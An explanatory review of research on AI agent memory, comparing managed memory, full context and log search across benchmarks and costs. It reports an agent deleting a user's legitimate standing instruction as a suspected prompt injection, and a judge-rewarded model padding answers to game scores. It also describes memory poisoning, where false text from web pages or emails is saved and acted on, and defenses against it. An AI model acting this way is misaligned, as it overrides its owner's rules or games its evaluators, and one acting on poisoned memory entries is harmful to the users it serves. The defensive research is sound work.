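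The argument about rewards is sound but incomplete, and AgeMem's three stages are a small version of the same idea. A separate model would make credit harder to assign, a drawback Letta's proposal doesn't discuss. A task could fail because a note was bad or because the acting model misused a good one. Yan and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their two models and trained them one at a time to keep training stable.

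The proposal contains no measurements of a trained memory model. Letta says its research found that general-purpose models write memories that become vague after repeated revision, are too specific to reuse, or don't reliably change what an agent does. The proposal gives no figures for these problems. Letta also predicts that an agent will keep improving as its memory model does more work, although extra notes did not always help in Letta's sleep-time experiments.

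Letta promised to share more about memory models within weeks. At the start of December 2026, its list of research had three later entries, and none announced a trained memory model. Two are benchmarks, and the third is a shared format for recording what agents do. One of the benchmarks, Letta's *Evaluating Memory in Production Agents*, compares how well existing models write and use memory. Letta would need these tools to train and test a memory model, but they aren't evidence that one works.

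Others had trained dedicated memory models before Letta's proposal. Memory-R1's first model only edits entries. *mem-agent*, released by the developer Dria in October 2025, is a version of Qwen3 4B trained to find information in a memory, update it, and ask for clarification when a request is unclear or contradicts what is stored. Letta would go further and reward a memory for its effect across a long series of different tasks and across different models that read it.

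### How far do the results carry over?

AgeMem, AtomMem, VerMem and Memory-R1 all used small models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and several of those models date from 2024. A small model has a lot to learn about using six tools, so training may help it more than it would help a frontier model. None of the four papers' main comparisons includes a leading commercial model prompted to use the same tools. That comparison would be useful because a stronger memory manager may be an alternative to a trained one. In Memory-R1, the trained answering model gained about 16 points when GPT-4o mini managed the entries, compared with 5 when Llama 3.1 8B did.

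The tasks are also short and artificial. AgeMem's prompts on HotpotQA averaged about 2,100 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's original context window. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they reset the memory after every task, so they didn't measure retention across sessions or users. Memory-R1 is a partial exception, since its conversations have many sessions and it was also tested on LongMemEval without further training. It improved there overall, but on questions about facts that had changed, the main version gained only 1.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 6.4 with Qwen2.5 7B.

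A trained model also learns whatever the reward measures. When Yan and colleagues rewarded the answering model for high scores from a judge, it gave long explanations where "Yes" would have been enough. The scores rose, but the answers matched the references less closely. A reward for good notes could similarly teach a model to write entries that look thorough to a verifier but waste space in the context window.

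Finally, AgeMem and VerMem transferred from HotpotQA to tasks in simulated houses and laboratories, but each kept the same model and tools. An agent that manages a directory of Markdown files needs different skills, such as choosing a file name that will still make sense in six months. To support Letta's proposal, researchers would also have to show that notes from a trained memory model help an acting model that was not involved in its training.

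## Does a managed memory beat a long context or a plain search of the log?

In tests so far, a managed memory (entries that a model has selected, written or revised) has usually not beaten a long context or a plain search of the log. When a history fits in the context window, a model that reads all of it tends to do about as well as one that reads a managed memory. Searching the original log is often as good too. The main exceptions involve facts that change and histories of more than about 100,000 tokens. A managed memory can also be much cheaper per question.

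Benchmark scores are hard to compare because they mix three abilities. The first is finding a past statement, such as the name of a restaurant that a user mentioned in March. The second is using the current version of a fact, such as the user's address after a move. The third is learning from earlier tasks to do later ones better, as when a coding agent remembers which command runs a project's tests. A log with a good search is enough to find a past statement. The case for writing notes is stronger when facts change or when an agent has to draw a lesson from many events.

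### The LoCoMo dispute

LoCoMo, a dataset that Maharana and colleagues introduced in 2024, mainly tests whether a system can find past statements. Each sample contains a series of dated, AI-generated conversations between two fictional speakers, followed by questions about what they said.

In April 2025, Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0 published LoCoMo results for their own software and several other systems, including MemGPT. MemGPT's creators disputed the MemGPT figures in Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), saying that they could find no way to load LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without substantially rewriting its code, and that Mem0 did not respond when they asked how it had produced the numbers. Mem0's figures for MemGPT match those in the A-MEM paper from two months earlier, so Chhikara and colleagues probably reused them. If so, it would be up to the A-MEM researchers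 to explain how they ran MemGPT.

Letta responded with a test of its own. It put each LoCoMo conversation in a file and gave an agent tools for searching the file by meaning or by exact text. These are the main results from both companies, all with GPT-4o mini:

| What the model could use | Who ran the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's best version, which stores facts in a graph | Mem0 | 68.5% |
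| The whole conversation in the prompt | Mem0 | 72.9% |
| A file with search tools | Letta | 74.0% |

Letta's agent could reword its searches and repeat them. In one of Letta's examples, it turns "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" into the query "Calvin motivation setbacks". The agent wrote nothing to memory, so MemGPT's own creators beat a managed memory without using MemGPT's memory-writing tools. The one-point difference between file search and full context is too small to mean much, since two companies ran the tests with different prompts.

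Mem0's original paper itself reported the full-context result and argued for Mem0 on speed and cost. Mem0 has since replaced the method tested in that paper, and its *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) reports that the new version scores 92.5% on LoCoMo, using about 6,900 tokens per question. This large improvement doesn't show that managed memory has overtaken file search, because nobody has published a rerun of Letta's 2025 test under the same conditions.

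LoCoMo is a poor test for settling the question. By Mem0's count, its average conversation is about 26,000 tokens, a fifth of GPT-4o mini's context window, so the model can read it without external memory. Chhikara and colleagues left out one of the five question categories because it lacked reference answers. LoCoMo also has no separate category for facts that change. A later benchmark, LongMemEval, added one, according to Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026).

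### Longer histories and changing facts

LongMemEval's 500 questions draw on the 115,000-token chat histories mentioned earlier. They include questions about updated facts and some that can't be answered from the history, which test whether a system declines to answer.

On this benchmark, a managed memory has beaten full context. Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, found that GPT-4o answered 60.2% of the questions correctly with the whole history in its prompt and 71.2% with Zep's dated graph. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models handle long inputs better, so the 11-point gap may have narrowed or closed. Mem0 reports 94.4% for its current software.

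Zep's comparison did not include a plain search of the log, which turns out to be a stronger competitor. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a single static search of the stored history. It used LongMemEval and two other benchmarks, each with three models ranging from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Luna. The memory systems scored lower than the single search in 90 of the 99 results, and they usually cost far more to run.

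One paper defines the net value of a memory as its benefit minus its "tax". The benefit is the number of questions that only the memory system answers correctly, and the tax is the number that only the plain search answers correctly. In a hypothetical example, a memory system that gains 8 questions in 100 and loses 14 has a net value of −6. A system with a negative net value can still be useful for some kinds of questions. The same step, such as extracting short facts from a conversation, helped on some questions and hurt on others.

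A more capable model may need even less help from a managed memory. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (December 2026) reported that an agent searching its own event logs did best on all the major memory benchmarks, and that this method improved as the model did. Adding dreaming, the background rewriting described earlier, gave strong models no further gain. These results fit the pattern in *Memory Tax*. Kumar published them for Hatchery, a developer software company.

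Neither result shows what happens when facts change. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that tests this separately. The version presented at ICLR 2026 lists four abilities: accurate retrieval, learning during the test, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting, which means dropping information that no longer applies. The systems tested included models with long contexts, retrieval systems, and agents with external memory, and none did well at all four.

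The best evidence for updating entries comes from a benchmark called MERIT. Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks that depended on facts from earlier episodes. An automated check confirmed that agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks. With memory, they succeeded 55% to 100% of the time. On tasks where a fact had changed, the type of memory mattered a great deal:

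| Memory | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Search by embedding | 30% to 95%, depending on the model |
| Stores that update when new information arrives | 70% to 100% |

The second group included a store of structured facts and, more surprisingly, a summary written by a language model. Adding search to the fact store made results worse. Even when agents retrieved the correct value, they acted on it only 55% of the time.

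MemGPT's editable working context should help most when facts change, although none of the published figures are for MemGPT itself. But a memory full of outdated facts can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which researchers reversed the facts an agent had learned. An agent with no memory then scored 0.31. Agents with append-only memory scored 0.21, as did agents whose memory let the latest entry replace earlier ones, so overwriting does not fully solve the problem.

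### Do agents learn from their own experience?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents get better at a job with practice. The benchmark gives an agent a series of related problems in each of six domains, and each domain has a hidden pattern the agent can discover. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each domain. Joseph Gonzalez co-authored both this benchmark and MemGPT, but the benchmark did not test MemGPT or Letta.

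In the database domain, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. Its database has obscure column names and inconsistent formats. The table of electronics reviews is called `g2_reviews`, a column called `vrf` marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward for a correct answer is the share of those queries it leaves unused. After question 20, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

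To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated a normalized gain:

*ĝ* = (*r*(experienced) − *r*(fresh)) / (*r*(max) − *r*(fresh))

Here *r*(experienced) and *r*(fresh) are the average rewards in the two runs, and *r*(max) is the highest possible average reward. Suppose an agent needs three exploratory queries to answer a question when it starts fresh, but only one after it has learned the column names. Its reward rises from 0.80 to 0.93. Since the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.13 of the available 0.20, or 67%. The gain is zero if experience made no difference and negative if it lowered the reward.

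The full-context systems kept the entire history in the window unless it grew too long. The others handled it in different ways:

- *Notepad* had the model update a set of structured notes at every turn, and included those notes in the next step.
- *Mem0* automatically extracted memories at each step and retrieved the ten most relevant.
- *ACE* maintained a playbook of lessons and updated it after each problem.
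- *Claude Code* and *Codex*, two coding agents, kept one continuous conversation and condensed it as it grew.

The published ranking lists all systems together, but comparing systems that use the same model is more informative:

| Model | System | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
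| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| | Full context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| | Full context | 6.2% | $15.20 |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, no managed memory clearly beat plain full context with any model, and ACE cost more than three times as much as full context for less than half the gain. But their conclusion that full context outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory is too strong. Full context had the highest gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it tied with Mem0 on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these differences are also within the margins of error, which run from about 3 to 9 points.

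The notepad is the closest of these systems to MemGPT's working context, because the model writes it and always sees it. Its 7-point deficit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks different when broken down by domain. The gains below apply the formula to the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each domain:

| Domain | Length | What an agent can learn | Full context | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
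| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, even silent ones | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where the code and tests are in two projects | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Disease forecasting | 20 studies | Which traits affect survival in an invented disease | 6.9% | 16.5% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | How the database is organized | 25.3% | 11.2% |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three kinds of opponents | 2.8% | −24.5% |
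| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Average | | | 25.4% | 18.2% |

Poker accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the averages. Without any experience, the model won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands. It won 340 with the full history but only 115 with its own notes. Opponents changed several times during the series, and notes about one player's habits could easily have misled the model about the next, but the totals don't show whether this happened.

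The notepad's higher gain in disease forecasting is also less impressive than it looks, because its score there was the lowest of all 12 systems in the full ranking. The gain was large only because the same setup did even worse when it started fresh, with a total of −1.58, while the full-context setup with the same model started from 0.58. The researchers ran each fresh baseline only once but averaged most of the experienced runs over five attempts. One unlucky baseline run could therefore distort a gain considerably, and the published margins of error don't account for this.

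Which memory worked better also depended on the task. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 36% on database questions, compared with 24% for full context. In those questions, an agent mostly needs short, stable facts, such as the unit of a price. On radio monitoring, full context gained 38% and Mem0 gained 20%. That task requires tracking up to 13 channels over 90 scans, but Mem0 returned only ten memories at a time.

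The researchers also split each gain into the part from the first problem after a change in conditions and the part from later problems. A high gain on the first problem suggests that an agent has kept something useful. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this measure, while full context was better at adapting once feedback arrived. This is some evidence that writing notes helps a model carry over general lessons, even when it does worse overall.

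The notepad is an incomplete stand-in for MemGPT because it has no searchable log to make up for missing notes. Every sequence had 12 to 120 problems, which was short enough for full context to be practical. The researchers acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer.

### Do other tests of learning agree?

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did include Letta. Each of its 701 tasks has several sessions, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, an agent that bought a compact soundbar in one session has to choose a compatible wall mount in the next. A travel task starts with one person's itinerary and adds companions who want to join certain meals or stay in a better hotel than someone else. The other tasks involve web searches that add one condition at a time, and chains of results from mathematics and physics papers.

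The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed successfully, with three kinds of memory and two models:

| Model and memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Math | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, full context | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini, Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini, embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
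| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context | 13% | 0% | 6% | 37% | 40% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Letta | 0% | 0% | 23% | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, embedding search | 4% | 0% | 27% | 37% | 63% | 26% |

Letta beat full context only on the web search tasks, and embedding search beat Letta there too. These tasks produced by far the longest records, averaging 122,000 tokens, and full-context agents got worse more quickly as a task went on. Letta did particularly badly when an agent had to reuse exact details. On the travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89% of the individual constraints with the full history but only 15% with Letta. Letta was also slow, averaging 133 seconds per session with GPT-5 mini, compared with 74 for full context.

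These results support *Continual Learning Bench*'s finding that a dedicated memory doesn't reliably beat full context. They also show that a plain search can beat both, which *Continual Learning Bench* did not test. The math and physics columns are unreliable because they cover only 40 and 20 tasks, but the pattern was similar with both models.

However, MemoryArena doesn't test a MemGPT agent working as designed. It connected every memory system to the same task agent through a common interface. A program retrieved memories at the start of each session, inserted them into the prompt, and updated the memory when the session ended. The acting model could not choose when to search or what to save during a session. Letta's low scores are therefore better evidence about Letta as a storage service than about a model that manages its own memory.

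The agents also had difficulties other than memory. The researchers gave full-context agents the correct outcomes of all earlier sessions, along with short descriptions of useful procedures. This raised success by 16 percentage points in math but by only 2 to 5 points in shopping, travel and web search. A better memory can't help much when the model fails to use correct information already in its context. With a weak model, the tasks may not show any difference between kinds of memory. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on the travel tasks, agents with every kind of memory satisfied between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints.

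Letta, which sells agents of this kind, released its own test of how agents improve with memory, FrontierMemory, in October 2026. A headline in The New Stack, listed by ClawBeat, described a comparison of five agent harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent) whose results "weren't even close". That suggests the software around a model makes a large difference. The headline gives no comparison with full context or a search of the log, so it neither supports nor contradicts the other two benchmarks.

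Further tests suggest that the weak point is often how the model decides what to save or when to use its tools. Patronus AI's *Introducing MEMTRACK* reports that adding memory components did not significantly improve performance, and suggests that the models did not call memory tools effectively. GPT-5 scored about 60% on that benchmark.

The other test, Continual-ARC, uses small grid puzzles that come back later with new inputs. Trying an answer or asking for a demonstration uses up part of a fixed budget, so a useful memory should let an agent solve a returning puzzle with less of it. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports results for three agent harnesses with GPT-6 Luna. When agents chose what to write down, their notes saved almost none of the budget. One harness loaded its notes nearly every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice. When the researchers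 instead told agents to store one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved.

The same models could write useful memories once someone told them what form a useful memory takes. In MemGPT's terms, the editing tools may be adequate while the instructions about what to save are too vague. A developer who knows the task can write a more specific prompt, but a general-purpose assistant has to work out on its own what to save.

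### When does full context stop being practical?

The obvious limit of a long context is the size of the window. Few chats would fill GPT-6 Astra's million-token window, but an agent that does research or writes code produces text much faster. If every task left a record as long as the average web search in MemoryArena, nine tasks would overfill that window, and a window of 4 million tokens would hold about 32.

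A model's accuracy can decline before its context window is full, as it did in MemoryArena's web searches. But managed memories also have trouble with long histories. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the company's system scored 94.4% on LongMemEval, where histories are 115,000 tokens long, but 64.1% on BEAM-1M, where they are about a million. The two benchmarks have different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

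Cost is a stronger argument against full context. Suppose a user has a history of a million tokens, and a provider charges an invented price of $2 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million for cached text. A full-context system has to process the entire history for each new question. Mem0's figure is 6,900 tokens per question, about 145 times fewer. An agent that searches the log three times and then answers might process 27,000 tokens, as in the earlier MemGPT example.

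A managed memory also has to be written. At 50 tokens per message, a million tokens is 10,000 exchanges between user and assistant. If a model processes 1,000 tokens to extract memories from each exchange, that makes 10 million tokens, or $20, before the user has asked anything. The totals below include that cost but leave out the text the models generate:

| Method | Cost per question | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
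|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, no cache | $2.00 | $20.00 | $200.00 | $2,000.00 |
| Full context, cached after the first question | $0.20 | $3.80 | $21.80 | $201.80 |
| An agent searching the log | $0.054 | $0.54 | $5.40 | $54.00 |
| Managed memory | $0.014 | $20.14 | $21.38 | $33.80 |

The managed memory becomes cheaper than full context after about 10 questions without a cache, or about 100 with one. Every message from the user counts as a question here, even a thank-you. The cached price applies only while the provider keeps the text in its cache, so someone who asks one question a day may pay the full price each time.

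Searching the log is the cheapest option for up to about 500 questions, because it avoids processing conversations that never come up again. Searching loses this advantage sooner if the agent needs many searches to find an answer, or if many users ask about the same history.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, by contrast, full context and Mem0 cost almost the same with GPT-5.4. The histories were much shorter, and the researchers used caching where they could. Mishra found that full context was never economical in MERIT, where the best alternative in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much benefit per dollar. But the study's 23,440 episodes cost $42.57 in total, less than a fifth of a cent each. At that price, even a fourfold difference in efficiency comes to a fraction of a cent per episode, so a developer might reasonably choose whichever method makes fewer mistakes.

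## What goes wrong in a memory that a model writes for itself?

A model that writes its own memory can damage it by rewriting useful notes until they mislead, or by leaving outdated entries that a later search may retrieve. It can also save false text from an outsider and use it as fact weeks later. Most remedies keep the original records or check an entry before using it, which requires some extra storage, tokens or time.

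### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its notes?

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly turns its experience into general lessons. The researchers used several existing environments, including ALFWorld's household tasks and a simulated online store called WebShop. They also built their own, ARC-AGI Stream, in which the model writes short programs that transform grids of colored cells. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting shapes with one of seven ways of changing them. For example, a puzzle might require finding the largest shape and recoloring it. Because of this design, the researchers knew which puzzles should share a lesson.

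The researchers compared two ways of writing the lessons. In one, a model read all the records of past attempts and wrote its lessons in a single pass. In the other, it received a few records at a time and revised its lessons after each batch, as an agent in daily use would have to. To make sure that mistakes in the records weren't the problem, they often supplied correct solutions.

The paper's best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model went through the puzzles repeatedly, and after each one it saw the correct solution and revised its lessons. By the tenth round, it could solve only 10 of the 19 with those lessons in its prompt. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the body 54% is roughly the success rate.) With lessons written in one pass, the model still solved nearly all the puzzles.

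A fall from 100% exaggerates the harm, because the researchers chose these puzzles for having been solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time. When they repeated the test ten times, accuracy averaged 55.8% with revised lessons and 70.0% with lessons from one pass. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a better comparison with no memory:

| Lessons in the prompt | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
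|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

Bad luck can't explain the last column. The model had solved each of these puzzles in at least half of its runs without memory, so ten failures in a row should happen about one time in a thousand. After one round of updates, it happened with 11 puzzles. The model now solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, so the average score hardly moved and hid the fact that the first lessons had made some puzzles easier and others apparently impossible.

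In other environments, memory helped at first and then stopped helping. On WebShop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons drawn from 8 examples, but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

The test closest to MemGPT's arrangement gave a coding agent called OpenCode full control over its memory, so the acting model could inspect, revise and delete whatever it liked. These are its scores on 50 puzzles:

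| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some of each decline is expected, because the best of several scores usually includes some luck. Even so, two of the four models ended up scoring lower than they did with no memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven memory frameworks, and each fell from its peak in at least one setting. Letta's score dropped 12 points on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, but less than 1 point on WebShop when Claude Sonnet 5 ran it.

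### Why do the lessons get worse?

Zhang and colleagues found three kinds of bad lesson. Some combined experiences that had little in common. Others lost the condition that determined when they applied. In ALFWorld, for example, some tasks require the agent to move an object and similar ones require it to clean the object first, so a lesson from one kind of task can mislead the agent on the other. The third kind came from a model that saw only one family of puzzles and wrote lessons that worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

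A single bad note can make an agent perform much worse. One note in a WebShop memory led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the item, and deleting that note raised the success rate.

To find out which part of the process was at fault, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles. After 400 updates of one puzzle each, the scores were:

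| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging step, but these figures only partly support that. Letting the model only add lessons gained about 7 points, which is within the usual variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons gained another 20 points, so reading its earlier mistakes may have harmed the model more than editing them did. That gain disappeared with batches of eight puzzles. Letting the model delete lessons but not rewrite them helped at both batch sizes. A sensible rule would be to let a model delete a bad note and write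 a new one from the original record, but not keep rewording the old one.

Updating the memory less often also helped. Accuracy was 59.0% when the model saw 32 puzzles at a time and 43.2% when it saw one. This is a point in favor of background memory agents, which can go through many conversations at once.

### Do raw records work better?

Agents often do better with records of past attempts than with lessons written from them. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 51.6% of the time with no memory, 75.3% with lessons from ACE (the playbook system described earlier), and 91.1% with summarized logs of past attempts, which the model never combined into general lessons. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with the logs.

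When agents could choose whether to keep a raw record, delete it or turn it into a lesson, they mostly kept the records. Zhang and colleagues report that this doubled accuracy compared with agents that had to write lessons at every step. Their results over ten repeated runs were more mixed. Agents with a choice scored 49.0% against 43.2% when they updated after every puzzle, but 39.8% against 47.8% when they updated in batches of eight, perhaps because these scores were measured using the lessons without the raw records.

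Raw records grow without limit, and the researchers accept this as a reason to write lessons eventually. Keeping every record in the prompt is expensive, as the earlier cost comparison showed, but it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. When the researchers padded prompts to about 790,000 tokens with irrelevant puzzles, accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

A simpler remedy is to make the model rely less on its notes. An automatic search for better prompts found one that raised accuracy with degraded lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. This prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. But a model with this instruction may also ignore good notes.

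### Which models keep a used memory in order?

In July 2026, Letta released results from Context-Bench V2, a private test of how models handle memories that have already been in use for a long time. It based them on its own internal agents, such as an office manager and a support agent. Many of these memories had become messy, so Letta ran each scenario with both the original memory and a tidied copy. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored each conversation against a rubric. The test covers four abilities:

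- *adherence*, following the rules and identity set out in memory
- *retrieval*, recognizing that something relevant is in storage and fetching it
- *generalization*, turning specific feedback into a lasting lesson
- *hygiene*, editing memory so that it stays accurate and easy to navigate

In one scenario, an agent's memory contained three dated corrections about office orders when the user made another complaint. Claude Fable 5 turned the corrections into a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna kept them unchanged and added a fourth.

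Letta considers the general rule the better result, which is reasonable because repeated corrections suggest that the existing notes aren't changing the agent's behavior. But merging specific cases into a rule is also the step that went wrong in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Suppose the corrections were about lunches for a visiting client with a nut allergy. A rule against ordering nuts would be right during the visit but pointless afterwards, and it would leave out the dates that could show it had expired. Letta's software would at least keep the original corrections in its Git history.

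In a memory hygiene scenario, the same rule appeared in three places. Strong models such as Claude Opus 5 removed the outdated copies, while weaker models made small edits that left contradictory versions.

Letta also found that GLM-5.2 does well on coding benchmarks but was among the weakest models at writing memory and at following it. This one example shows that a developer can't safely use coding scores to choose a model to write memory, though it doesn't show that the two skills are unrelated in general. The test is private, so outsiders can't rerun it, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested and shared the lead in following memory.

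### What if the model never changes old entries?

An agent could avoid faulty rewriting by only ever adding entries. The result mentioned earlier, in which such a memory was worse than none, comes from an August 2026 study by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), *TEPA*. In their main test, the memory records which tool worked for each kind of task. Partway through, the rules reverse and a different tool becomes the right one. A second version uses real files, and the software that can handle one type of file changes. The other tests involve user preferences and facts stated in text. This table shows success after the reversal in the first three tests, and overall accuracy in the last:

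| Test | No memory | Only adds entries | Latest entry replaces earlier ones | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | Not reported | 87.2% |
| Facts stated in text | Not reported | 58.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

TEPA, the researchers' own system, counts how often each entry has proved right (*s*) and wrong (*f*), and estimates its reliability as

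*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

It withdraws an entry once it has at least five observations and *q* falls below 0.3. That rule alone would keep an entry with 20 successes through 48 failures, so a second rule withdraws any entry whose recent success rate drops below 34%. Withdrawn entries go into an archive that ordinary searches don't cover.

In the first three tests, a fixed program chose the actions. A language model might have scored higher by noticing that an entry kept failing. Replacing old entries did poorly in the tool tests partly because that system saved only successful choices, so after the reversal it kept the old choice until a new one happened to work. In the last test, where the text stated each new fact directly and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the questions, simple replacement did as well as TEPA. Over the whole series of preference tasks, the best version of TEPA did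 no better than having no memory.

Zhou and colleagues also work out when an unpruned memory becomes worse than none. If a search returns an outdated entry with probability *ξ*, the agent follows it with probability *η*, and the entries that are still correct improve success by *b*, memory does net harm when

*ξη* > *b*

If a search returned outdated entries for 60% of questions and the agent followed them half the time, it would lose 30 percentage points of accuracy. Correct entries would have to add at least that much to offset the loss.

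The two studies suggest that facts and lessons should be treated differently. A new fact, such as a changed address, completely replaces the old one, so the two don't need to be blended. A lesson combines many events, and each rewrite can lose some of them. This fits Mishra's provisional advice to use a memory that overwrites when facts get revised.

Even overwriting facts has risks. In one of Murshed's tests, a model reviewed the five stored facts most similar to each new statement and chose to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Outdated answers fell to 1.3%, but the search no longer returned any version of 13.3% of the facts, because the model had deleted facts about other people or things. In another test, a model added its own knowledge to the store. The test data ended in 2020, but a quarter of the top entries mentioned a later year.

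Correcting a fact also doesn't correct conclusions already drawn from it. If an agent changes Dana's employer from Acme to Borealis, a note that Dana can approve Acme's invoices may remain. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this with 462 questions. Correcting only the original fact gave 90.7% accuracy, and also removing the outdated conclusion gave 99.6%.

A model can retrieve everything relevant and still answer incorrectly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the evidence needed for 306 questions. The model got 36 wrong, and model judges attributed 16 of those errors to using an outdated state.

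### What if the false entry comes from someone else?

An agent that reads web pages, emails or shared files may save false or malicious text from them and later treat it as reliable. With static retrieval, such an error affects only the answers for which a search returns it. But an error in a changing memory can persist and lead to more errors, as Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. For example, an agent may act on a false entry, record the result as a success and so create another false entry.

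*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests have found agents highly vulnerable to this. Some defenses have a second model inspect entries continuously, which adds time and computation to every task. Others keep suspect entries in a separate store, which takes more space and can leave gaps in what the agent knows.

DREAM, a defense against malicious memory entries, gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight during a search. It gradually lowers the weight of entries that seem abnormal and raises the weight of those that have proved useful. A wrongly suspected entry can therefore regain weight, which would be impossible if it had been deleted. DREAM reduced the success rate of one class of attack by more than 95%. It used up to 37.7% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard, an earlier defense that combines checking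 with a separate store. But DREAM assumes that only a small share of entries are malicious.

Lam and colleagues propose stopping bad entries before they enter long-term memory, by checking them for consistency and permission. They present this as a conceptual design, so there are no test results to weigh against its drawbacks. They acknowledge that more checking makes an agent slower. Strict checks could also reject a true update because it contradicts an old entry.

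A model can also be too suspicious of its memory. In one of Letta's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 deleted a legitimate standing instruction from its memory, describing it as "exactly the shape of a prompt injection", meaning text planted to manipulate a model. A user might not notice until the agent stopped following the rule, and would then have to work out why. When a rule is unexplained, a model has little basis for telling an owner's odd request from an attack, so it needs a trustworthy record of who wrote each entry as well as better judgment.

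### How does GitHub Copilot check its memories?

In January 2026, GitHub described a memory system for Copilot, its family of coding agents. When an agent discovers something likely to affect future work, it uses a tool call to save a memory. Each entry includes the fact, the reason for saving it, and citations to specific lines of code.

In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change notices that the same version number appears in three files, one each for the client, the server and the documentation. It saves a note that the three numbers must match and cites the line in each file. If a developer later updates only one, the agent can point out the other two.

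When a new session starts, the software adds the project's most recent memories to the prompt. The agent has instructions to read the cited lines before using a memory. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, it should save a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, it should save the memory again, which renews its date.

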